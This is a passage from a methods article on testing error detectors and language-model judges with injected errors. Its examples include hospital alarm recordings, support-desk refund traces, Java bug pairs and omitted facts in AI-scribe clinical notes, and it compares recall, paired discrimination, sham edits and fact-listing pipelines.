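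### Errors in the good records

Clean parents need checking too, even if they come from a trusted source. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 machine-generated programming tasks in which 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. If a test set used such solutions as its good records, a detector with R = 0.90 and F = 0.05 would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 16%. Editing a faulty solution would also produce a record containing an error that the testers did not plan and cannot locate.

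A record that passes a set of tests can still contain an error. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined AI-written code changes (patches) for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. For each patch that passed every test, an AI auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the reference solution would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of these patches.

Not every such difference is an error, because a problem may have more than one good solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthened the benchmark's tests, using deliberately faulty patches to find what the old tests missed. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger tests still rejected 2,184 (about 20%)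 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. The true share of faulty patches could be lower if some remaining tests are also too strict.

### Execution, a second model or an expert

**Execution** is the most direct way to verify an injected error when the record is a program. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and trained models on them to turn correct code into faulty code. They kept a bug only if it made a previously passing test fail, and people also checked that it was not trivial. The better of their two methods produced a usable bug for 94.0% of targets, with up to five attempts at each. For the bedside monitor, the equivalent is a script that measures when each alarm starts and how long it lasts.

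A failed test shows that an edit changed the behaviour, but it shows an error only if the test reflects a real requirement. A passed test is harder to interpret, because the edit may be harmless or may be a real error that the test does not cover. *BugGen* (2025) inserted bugs into hardware designs, and the standard tests missed 104 of them, roughly 10%. Execution alone cannot show which of these were real errors. If testers discard all 104, they keep only errors that existing tests can find. Those are probably easier to detect than average, so the detector's measured recall may be too high.

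**A second model** can check records that can't be executed, and it can also review records that have passed an automatic check. In *FormalRx* (2026), a model injected errors into about 17,000 pairs of mathematical statements and their correct formal versions, producing about 70,000 faulty candidates. Of these, 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 of those passed a second model's review. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model to check pairs of conversations in which one conversation should contain a single flaw in a specified turn. The checks cut 1,200 pairs to 821. They then removed pairs on which all the judges under test had given the same verdict, read 120 of the remainder, and found 17 mislabelled or ambiguous.

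Those 17 were concentrated among the pairs the judges found hardest. Tang and colleagues therefore dropped the hardest 5% of pairs from the published set, although hard pairs with correct labels best separate strong judges. They also used the same model to write and check the conversations, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) describes a safer arrangement. One company's model writes the faulty program, a different company's model reviews it, and people settle the disagreements, which make up at most 10% of cases.

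Testers can also look for bad labels by comparing the answers of many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 benchmark items and flagged those where stronger models were more likely to disagree with the label. A language model that weighed the arguments for each answer judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. One benchmark, RM-Bench, had made bad chat answers by injecting factual errors into good ones, and people had verified them. The method still flagged 13% to 32% of these items, depending on the subset. Many of the flagged items may well contain real errors, but some pair a very short good answer with a detailed flawed one, and a judge could reasonably prefer the detail.

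Experts can judge both whether a record is a failure and whether it contains the intended error. Kong and colleagues' filter for multi-agent runs had not settled whether the runs contained the intended errors, so three experts classified the main error in each run they reviewed without seeing the planned label. Kong and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.81 between the planned labels and the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels are mostly sound but not certain.

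Expert review is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites one study that needed 15 minutes per mutant and another that spent six person-months on 1,230 mutants. At 15 minutes each, the hospital's 300 edited recordings would take experts 75 hours to check. Testers may therefore prefer to check all of them by script and have experts read only a random sample.

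The sample size needed depends on the rate of bad labels to be ruled out. If a fraction *e* of the labels are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items include none of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. If 30% of the labels are bad, 13 items give a 99% chance of seeing at least one, but if 10% are bad, it takes 44. Finding no bad labels in 20 items therefore rules out a rate as high as Ballı's, but *e* could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. For a detector with R = 0.90 and F = 0.05, that could lower measured recall by 12 points. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in their final sample of 100, which lowers the upper limit on *e* to 3%.

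These limits apply only to the group that was sampled. The hospital has six operators, and a fault in one script could spoil all 50 of its recordings. A random sample of 20 from the whole set would include only three or four of those 50, so testers should sample each operator's recordings separately.

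## Does the detector respond to the error or to traces of the edit?

Even if every label is correct, a detector can score well on injected errors without recognising them. It may respond to a trace of the edit, such as the digital silence that replaces a deleted alarm, or it may flag so many recordings, good and bad, that it catches most of the failures. Recall can be the same in both cases, so testers need other comparisons to tell them apart.

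Suppose three detectors each flag 90 of 100 hospital recordings from which testers have deleted an alarm. The testers also run the detectors on the unedited originals and on 100 sham edits, which use the same tools as a real injection but leave the record correct. Here, each sham edit replaces a stretch of ward hum with digital silence in a recording where no alarm was due.

| What the detector responds to | Deleted alarms flagged | Clean parents flagged | Sham edits flagged |
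|---|---|---|---|
| Missing alarms | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital silence | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Almost any recording | 90 | 88 | 88 |

Testing on the clean parents is enough to identify the detector that flags almost everything, but only the sham edits can identify the one that responds to digital silence, because the clean parents contain none.

### Traces that common edits leave

Joining two pieces of audio leaves an abrupt jump in the waveform, which spreads energy into frequencies where speech has almost none. In *Analyzing the Impact of Splicing Artifacts in Partially Fake Speech Signals*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2024) flagged recordings in which the energy at those frequencies varied by more than a threshold. This method needed no training, yet it had equal error rates of 6.16% and 7.36% on two collections of partly fake speech. (The equal error rate is the rate at which a detector misses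 fakes when its threshold is set so that it flags genuine recordings at the same rate.) Two trained detectors from other teams did slightly worse, at 6.19% and 6.33%, on the first collection, whose builders had blended the joins to hide them.

A detector can also use silence to identify fake speech. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for testing detectors of synthetic speech, genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of a speech model, then trimmed these silences from the test recordings only. The equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. Trimming also changes which four seconds of a long recording the classifier receives, so the missing silence may not explain the whole rise.

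Some edits alter parts of a record that the editor meant to leave alone. Inpainting software uses a generative model to replace one region of a photograph, but it often compresses and reconstructs the whole image with an autoencoder, which slightly changes the rest of the picture too. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) put the original pixels back everywhere outside the replaced region. One commercial detector's recall fell from 83% to 10% and another's from 86% to 12%, although the fake content was still there. A trace does not harm a test if the cases the detector meets in use also carry it, and ordinary inpainting does leave this one. But several widely used tools can already restore the untouched pixels, which removes the trace.

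Injecting an error can leave traces in a text's length and style. Deleting a fact shortens a clinical note, and an error written by a language model is in that model's phrasing. In Ballı's faulty data set, a detector could have identified most of the "wrong" answers by length alone, without using the passage they were supposed to contradict.

### Two forms of paired discrimination

The first form of paired discrimination is the difference in flag rates:

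Δ = share of edited records flagged − share of clean parents flagged = (b − c) ÷ n

where *n* is the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the detector flags only the edited record, and *c* the number in which it flags only the parent. The second form is the share of pairs that the detector orders correctly, by treating the edited record as the worse of the two. Guessing gives 50%. Testers can compare the scores that the detector gives to each record separately, or show it both records and ask which one contains the error.

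Suppose a detector gives these verdicts on 100 pairs of hospital recordings:

| | Parent flagged | Parent not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited recording flagged** | 30 | 50 |
| **Edited recording not flagged** | 5 | 15 |

The detector's recall is 80%, but it also flags 35% of the parents, so Δ is 45 percentage points. The formula gives the same answer, (50 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0.45. For the second form, the edited recording must have the higher suspicion score in the 50 pairs where the detector flagged only that recording. If it also has the higher score in 35 of the 45 pairs where both recordings got the same verdict, the detector orders 85% of the pairs correctly.

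The two forms can give very different results. If a detector scores every edited recording 0.4 and every parent 0.3, it orders all the pairs correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and Δ is zero. Correct ordering shows that the detector has some information about the edit, and Δ measures whether that information changes its verdicts. In use, a detector usually gets one recording with no clean version for comparison, so Δ is closer to the actual task. Both forms give a high score to a detector that relies on edit traces, since the parents have none.

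### Recall on faults that a judge could not see

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how far recall can overstate detection. The study simulates a support desk that handles refund requests. A script follows the desk's procedure without mistakes: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. An injector changes one step and replays the edited run. The 400 test runs include 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults.

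Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged. One judge, the language model Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the request and the reply, so it could not detect these four. A second judge used the same model but saw every step and had instructions to check each one. The table shows recall, with Δ in percentage points in brackets. Mohammadi calculated Δ from the 251 faults whose clean parents were also in the test set.

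| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% (+66) | 96% (+96) |
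| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+16) | 18% (+18) |
| *Clean runs flagged* | | *33%* | *0%* |

The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four faults it could not see, because it would have flagged the same replies without any fault. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 that escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Recall was highest for skipped checks and wrong amounts because the injector could place those two faults only in runs where a refund was due. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October on the same judge inputs, but with newer software for running the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still zero.

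Separating the faults by their consequences did not solve the problem. For faults that led to the wrong refund or left the case unresolved, the reply-only judge had a recall of 84% but a Δ of only 39 points. For the other faults, its recall was 45% and its Δ was 5 points.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99%, but its Δ was about −1 point. Its F1 was still 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the reply-only judge, because three quarters of the runs contained a fault. It also named the correct step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so its choice of step carried some information about the faults even though its verdicts did not.

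The step-checking judge did much better, but it rarely checked the reply against the evidence. It caught one invented promise, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. Its performance depended on its instructions as well as its access to the steps. When Mohammadi gave the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, Δ on the four hidden faults fell from 100 points to 69.

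The judge's perfect discrimination on the hidden faults could still come from traces of the edits. In 75 runs, the injector changed the refund but kept the original reply, so the reply stated an amount that the customer did not receive. An AI agent doing the same job stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. This mismatch can't explain the whole result, since the judge also caught the other 125 hidden faults. But every clean run follows the same script, so any departure from the script marks an edit. A rule that required the script's exact sequence caught all 50 repeated look-ups with no false alarms, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs in which the study's main rule checker had found nothing wrong.

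Those 47 runs came from a small test on natural errors. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and the automatic checks found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops in the October rerun. The injected runs all ended with a message that the agent was looking into the request, but in the seven natural failures that the judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent an answer that read as if the request had been resolved.

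The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 natural failures, but also 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks. Thirteen failures from one model are too few for a reliable estimate of recall, and the checks could not detect two of the six fault types. Still, the step-checking judge flagged 88% of the injected early stops but under half of the natural ones, although both had the same label.

### A rule that only counts tokens

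Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, found that a difference in length could account for much of what trained models had learned about bugs. They studied Java methods that crash with a runtime exception, for example by using a missing value. Four collections of real bugs contained only 170 suitable pairs of faulty and repaired methods, so they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 4,900 new pairs modelled on the real ones.

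Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that each faulty method could throw the exception at the place the repair changed, and that the repair prevented it there. After one attempt to correct inadequate repairs, 4,275 pairs remained. For a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-5.5 wrote test programs without seeing Gemini's reasoning, and running them confirmed 84.2%. The other 79 may still be valid. GPT-5.5 found no usable input for 60 of them, usually because the rules barred it from forcing the surrounding code to misbehave.

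Eslamloo and Roy trained two code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, on the synthetic pairs and tested them on the real ones. They gave each model both versions of a method, and the model had to pick the faulty one. A much simpler rule, which treats the version with more tokens as the repair and picks at random if the lengths are equal, did better than either trained model because repairs often add a check. The table shows the share of real pairs ordered correctly, including results for three language models not trained on the task.

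| Method | All 170 pairs | 36 pairs whose repair adds no tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token-counting rule | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| CodeT5 | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 97.2% |

CodeBERT and CodeT5 fell to about chance on the 36 pairs without added tokens, which suggests that they had relied heavily on length. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94%, so the pairs did contain other usable evidence. Those two may have seen the original projects during training, but they also scored 96.7% and 98.6% on 210 of the newly written pairs. Llama was right 97.8% of the time when the faulty method came first and 62.8% when it came second, so testers who show a detector both records should try both orders.

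The length cue in these 170 pairs comes from human repairs, so such a cue can exist without injected errors. Testers who create bugs by deleting checks from good code would build the same cue into their test set.

The two forms of paired discrimination also gave very different results in the study. When GPT-5.5 saw one method at a time, it flagged 97.6% of the faulty methods but also 58.8% of the repaired ones, so Δ was only 39 points. When it saw both versions, it picked the faulty one 98.2% of the time. Teams have both versions when they review a proposed repair, but not when they search for unknown bugs.

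### Sham edits

Testers can measure a detector's response to the editing alone by using sham edits, which run the editing process without inserting an error. Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder without replacing anything, and one detector flagged 91% of them as fake. Swapping the generated region for real content changed the flag rate by only about one percentage point, so the detector was responding almost entirely to the autoencoder's reconstruction.

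Another option is to put the same trace in both conditions being compared. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, tested whether a change of emotion within a recording affects detectors of fake speech. They made many of the genuine test recordings by joining two clips, so they also joined clips with the same emotion as a control. Three of the seven detectors rated the audio around the joins as more likely to be fake. For one of them, the log-odds score rose by 4.5 when the emotion stayed the same and by 4.7 when it changed. The joins affected this detector, but they could explain little of the difference between the two conditions.

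In text, a sham edit should keep the features that make a failure look suspicious while making the record correct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. One control kept the answer but moved the date in the question to before the replacement, which made the citation correct. During a pilot, this exposed a judge that flagged almost every old citation, whatever date the question gave. In another control, the answer cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. When given the text of both standards but no record of replacements, the four main judges flagged citations of replaced standards 52 to 79 percentage points more often than these valid citations.

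Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason, since a judge can flag a bad answer for an unrelated fault. With both texts, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer standard, but never called that standard out of date.

A sham edit can rule out only the traces it reproduces. Shah and colleagues matched the updated standards to the replaced ones by title and date, among other features. After running the test, they realised that a replacement usually repeats most of the older standard's abstract, while an update does not. The judges may have used this overlap as a sign of replacement. In the hospital, replacing ward hum with silence would not reproduce the click that a careless cut leaves in the middle of an alarm.

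### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a simple rule or small classifier that uses only features that should not reveal the error, such as the length of a text or the size of a file. If it can tell edited records from clean ones, the test set contains a trace of the edit that a detector could use. The threshold for spliced speech and the token-counting rule are surface baselines. Testers can then score the detector separately on records where the cue is missing or suggests the wrong answer, as Eslamloo and Roy did with their 36 pairs.

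A detector may not use the same cue as a baseline that scores well. The token-counting rule did well on the full set of Java pairs, but GPT-5.5 was still accurate where the rule failed. Because a low baseline score rules out only the features the baseline was given, the detector may still be using a trace that nobody measured. It can also be hard to separate a surface feature from the error. A recording with a missed alarm is quieter than one with an alarm, so removing every difference in loudness would remove the error too.

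### Unseen operators and generators

Developers who train or tune a detector on injected errors can reserve some operators for testing. They might train it on deleted and shortened alarms and test it on wrong heart rates, or train it on errors written by one language model and test it on errors written by another. If recall does not fall much on the held-out errors, the detector is probably not relying on a trace peculiar to the training edits.

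Splitting by source record also matters here. Eslamloo and Roy's classifier for single Java methods reached an AUROC of 0.83 on real bugs when its training data included synthetic pairs modelled on those bugs. When they removed the related pairs, seven types of classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.61. No synthetic Java method was an exact copy of a real one, so checking for exact duplicates would not have revealed the problem.

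A detector that has never trained on edited records cannot have learned their traces from them, but it may still respond to those traces. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes a collection of fake videos in which every type with fake audio starts with a silence. Detectors trained on the fakes use this silence to spot them, while those trained only on real videos do not respond to it. However, none of Chen and Koppisetti's detectors had trained on the joined recordings, and three still reacted to the joins.

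If recall falls on an unseen operator, the detector may have relied on a trace that this operator doesn't leave, or the new errors may be harder to detect. If recall stays stable, all the operators may still share a trace, such as a mark from the software that saves the edited files. Changing the language model has the same limitation. The methods that Claude wrote for *RXSynth* had a median of 1.43 lines per statement, compared with 1.75 in the real code, and another model might write equally dense code.

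## Removed information: a test on clinical notes

A careful deletion leaves no false statement and may leave no trace of the edit, so the detector has to detect that something is missing. Clinical notes are a demanding test of this. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A common check is to have a second model, the judge, compare the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges detect omissions, which are facts established in the consultation but missing from the note.

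### Making sure a fact is gone

The team first needed complete notes to delete facts from. Two public collections of consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, come with reference notes, but a model that compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every one. PriMock57 averaged 10.7 discrepancies per note and ACI-Bench 7.1, and more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. The model applied a strict standard, and PriMock57's notes are brief by design, so a doctor might have left out some of these facts on purpose. Still, using these notes as error-free originals would mean deleting facts from records that already had gaps.

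The team therefore started from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three more model calls checked the list. Models then repaired the reference note to match the list, although 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. When the team tested the listing step on invented consultations whose facts were already written down, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

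Facts were hard to delete completely because clinical notes often repeat them. Of the 1,791 facts that the team located in the repaired notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. The team tried to remove 126 facts completely, but a panel of two models verified only 71 of these deletions (56%). Of the 55 that failed, 29 left the fact in the note in some form and 28 left text that no longer read naturally. Some failed because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's "past surgical and medical history".

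Discarding the failed deletions keeps the labels sound but tilts the test towards facts that a note states only once. To cover the others, the team also made partial deletions, and the panel verified 114 of 151. Suppose a note records a positive Murphy's sign (pain on pressing below the right ribs, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder) under "Examination" and cites it again under "Assessment". The team would classify the omission by how much of the fact survives:

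| Surviving trace | What the edited note still contains | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | Neither mention of the sign | 150 |
| Fragment | Part of the finding, such as "tender abdomen" | 86 |
| Restatement | The full mention under "Assessment" | 57 |

A surviving trace is a remnant of the removed fact, not an edit trace. The full set has 500 pairs, each made up of an edited note and the clean note it was made from. The team left out five pairs whose consultations it had used to develop a prompt. It scored the judges on the remaining 495 edited notes, of which 293 had information removed and 202 had content added or altered. These edited notes were made from 112 clean notes.

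### Judges notice what is present

The team built eight judges by combining three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. All eight used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Paired discrimination here is the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly, with ties counting as half.

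The eight judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best of them checked for completeness, gave a score and combined eight answers. It ordered 0.69 of the pairs correctly when the fact was completely gone, 0.61 when a fragment of it remained, and 0.53 when a restatement of it remained.

On single notes, this judge flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean parents, a difference that could be chance. The two judges that checked for completeness and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean parents. Asking about completeness had mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing.

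Changing the wording of the judge's instructions also had a limited effect. The team works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools. The instructions for Composo's production judge included a line saying that omissions are not errors, and deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised recall from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was already 12.1% and paired discrimination was still only 0.56.

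The two kinds of error are not perfectly matched, because all the notes with added or altered content came from an earlier build of the test, while most of the omissions were new. When the team used only the new omissions, the best judge's gap widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329, but the team had no newly built additions or alterations to compare them with. Traces left by editing are unlikely to explain the gap. A rule that rated shorter notes lower would order nearly all the new omission pairs correctly, and the judges clearly weren't using that cue.

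A more likely explanation is that an omission gives the judge no statement to check. The judge can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but to notice a missing one, it must first work out what the note should contain and then look for each item. A request for one overall score does not require it to do either.

### The same gap outside medicine

Language models can miss deletions even when they have the original to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%, and only 31% on code.

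The researchers also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines. They scored about 99% on poems, compared with 30% to 74% for deleted lines. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to find a single omission in a long note.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", the three models' average F1 rose from 48% to 66%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the markers also show where the gaps are. Markers would not help a judge of clinical notes, because whoever placed them would already need to know what was missing.

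Newer models still show the gap, though it may be narrowing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using two of the eight clinical prompts, scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. With the better prompt, it flagged 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of clean parents, which no ordinary GPT-5.4 judge matched. Some of this improvement may come from reasoning, which users cannot switch off in Gemini. When Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.4 reason more, its omission score with one plain prompt rose from 0.57 to 0.67 in a held-out part of the test. But its scores on added and altered content also rose, so the gap did not close.

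*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when models reviewed answer keys containing planted mistakes. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. With false alarms on clean answer keys subtracted, the detection rates were 30% for wrongly included answers and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both 2026 studies date from August, so neither covers models released since.

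People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the other errors. The task was different, so this only weakly suggests that the gap is specific to language models.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The judges did better when the task was to look for named facts. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of arranging this.

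In their pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, producing about 39 per consultation. Another removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or not worth recording, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and a further call rechecks any marked absent. If a critical fact is still absent, the pipeline flags the note and names the fact.

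The other method uses a single call that prompts the judge to list the important facts, check the note for each, and then give a score out of 10. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote this procedure while trying to improve an earlier prompt. The method worked poorly until the team let the judge reason at length. Most clean parents then scored exactly 10, so the team could flag anything lower. The figures below use the majority verdict of three runs.

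| Method | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Recall on omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single inventory prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods were a clear improvement but still missed most omissions. They did better on omissions graded critical, catching 39.7% and 58.9%.

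The list of facts accounts for only part of the pipeline's advantage. In one experiment, the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for a single overall score. The judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79 on the same pairs. By that comparison, the list accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain and the separate verdicts for the rest.

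How the verdicts are combined also matters. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. Clean parents contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On the held-out set, flagging notes with low averages caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, flagging notes missing at least one critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

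That rule depends heavily on what counts as critical. When absent supporting facts could also trigger a flag, recall rose to 59.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 35.7%. A physician graded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule and at first agreed that only one was critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six of the ten as critical and considered the other four worth recording but less serious.

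The evidence for the inventory prompt is less clear. On the held-out omissions, it and a plain prompt with the same room to reason both had a paired discrimination of 0.67. The inventory may have helped by giving clean notes a consistent score of 10, but the team did not check whether the plain prompt would do the same.

Checking for listed facts can also miss a false statement added to a note, because the addition usually leaves all the listed facts in place. This is why the pipeline scored only 0.66 on added and altered content. A team that used it would need another judge for those errors.

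The pipeline flagged none of the 57 restatements and the inventory prompt flagged four. Whether the unflagged ones are misses depends on the requirement. A note with a full restatement is acceptable if a fact may appear anywhere in the note, but it is a failure if the examination section must record every examination finding. Fox and colleagues favour the stricter view, because in 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the full set the surviving mention was under a different heading. Without the 57 restatements, recall would be about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the inventory prompt.

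### Does the test favour the pipeline?

The pipeline and the process that built the test both list facts from a transcript and check them against a note. The model that lists facts for the pipeline also built the fact lists for the test, and the model that audits the pipeline's list helped verify the deletions. If these models tend to miss the same kind of fact, the test will contain few omissions of that kind, and missing them will rarely lower the pipeline's score.

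Fox and colleagues reply with several pieces of evidence. They tested a simple fact-checking method that had its own prompts and used the judge model to list the facts. It scored 0.80 on the held-out omissions, about the same as the simpler pipeline. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on particular prompts or on using the same model to build the test and to list the facts. But this method also works by listing facts and checking them, so its score can't show that the test is fair to judges that work differently.

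They also point out that their listing step recovered 646 of 650 human-written facts, which makes large blind spots less likely, at least on invented consultations. Real recordings were harder. The first listing prompt produced unusable fact lists for 19 of the 57 consultations in PriMock57, so the team had to revise the process.

Fox, the physician who designed the study, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Fox did not know which system had produced which answer, and agreed with the pipeline every time. In six of the ten, the pipeline had identified the fact that the team deleted, so Fox was mainly confirming that the deletion had worked.

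The altered content has some outside support. The best ordinary judge scored 0.83 on a separate collection of errors labelled by physicians, compared with 0.94 on the team's own additions and alterations. The omissions have had no similar check, and nobody outside the team has established that clinicians would count them as failures. Fox and colleagues call this the main unresolved question about their test.

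### Notes from commercial scribes

Real scribe output offers a partial answer, because its omissions and other errors are the scribes' own. For *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the team ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. In 30 of the consultations, the team had planted details that scribes tend to mishandle, so errors provoked by those details are semi-natural.

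A model searched the notes for errors in twelve passes, and two models then tried to refute each important candidate. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived. For the judge test, the team used all 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 notes with no verified error of any kind. The team kept the rule for each detector from the injected test.

| Method | Recall, injected | Recall, scribe notes | False alarms, injected | False alarms, scribe notes |
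|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 29.9% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 51.7% | 2.7% | 22.4% |
| Single inventory prompt | 36.9% | 85.1% | 6.2% | 44.2% |

Recall rose for all three, but so did false alarms. The ordinary judge's false-alarm rate went from the highest of the three to the lowest. A small part of the inventory prompt's change comes from running it once per note instead of taking the majority result of three runs.

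The main cause is that real notes are incomplete in many places. In the injected test, models had repaired the clean parent notes until they contained the listed facts, and the team then removed one fact from each. The scribes' notes were not repaired in this way. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both tests, but found 2.0 absent per scribe note compared with 1.1 in the injected test. Each additional gap is another chance for a detector to flag the note, whether or not the note contains a verified omission.

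The higher recall therefore does not prove that natural omissions are easier to find. The 87 notes contained 284 verified findings of all kinds, including repeated reports of the same error, and a detector could flag a note for any of them. Only the pipeline identifies the missing fact. In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged, that fact matched the verified omission, judging by shared words. By this measure, it found the right omission in 39% of the 87 notes, compared with 30% under the strictest matching rule the team tried.

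The false-alarm rates are upper limits, because some of the 174 "clean" notes probably contain omissions that the verification missed or rejected. In the scribe study, when Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of candidate errors using the same model with a more lenient instruction, the share accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified error, depending on the standard. A physician reviewed nine candidates that the strict process had rejected despite rating them important, and judged all nine to be genuine failures.

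Lowering the threshold restored some of the inventory prompt's usefulness. In the injected test, at least 90% of clean parents had scored 10, but only 56% of the scribe notes without a verified error did. Flagging scores below 8 instead of below 10 cut false alarms from 44.2% to 5.2%, but also cut recall from 85.1% to 32.2%. The ordinary judge, at its original threshold, had a recall of 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms. At the new threshold, the inventory prompt found only two more of the 87 notes with omissions than the ordinary judge did, but flagged about half as many of the clean ones. The team chose the new threshold using the same notes it used to measure these results, so performance on new notes could be worse.

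One threshold may not suit every scribe, either, because the inventory prompt's false-alarm rate under the original rule ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. The team did not recalibrate the pipeline, so they have not shown that it can keep false alarms below 10% on real notes.

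## What it takes for injected errors to represent natural ones

All three methods that Fox and colleagues tried flagged a larger share of the commercial scribes' incomplete notes than of the notes with injected omissions. Both sets were missing facts, so the same type of error did not produce the same recall. Premise 3 requires injected errors to match natural ones in proportion and difficulty as well as kind. Researchers more often claim that their injected errors are realistic, which can mean any of four things.

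| Meaning of "realistic" | Question to ask | Consequence if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Looks natural | Do people mistake injected errors for natural ones? | The detector may also notice the editing |
| Same kinds | Does the test include every kind of natural error? | Recall on the missing kinds is unknown |
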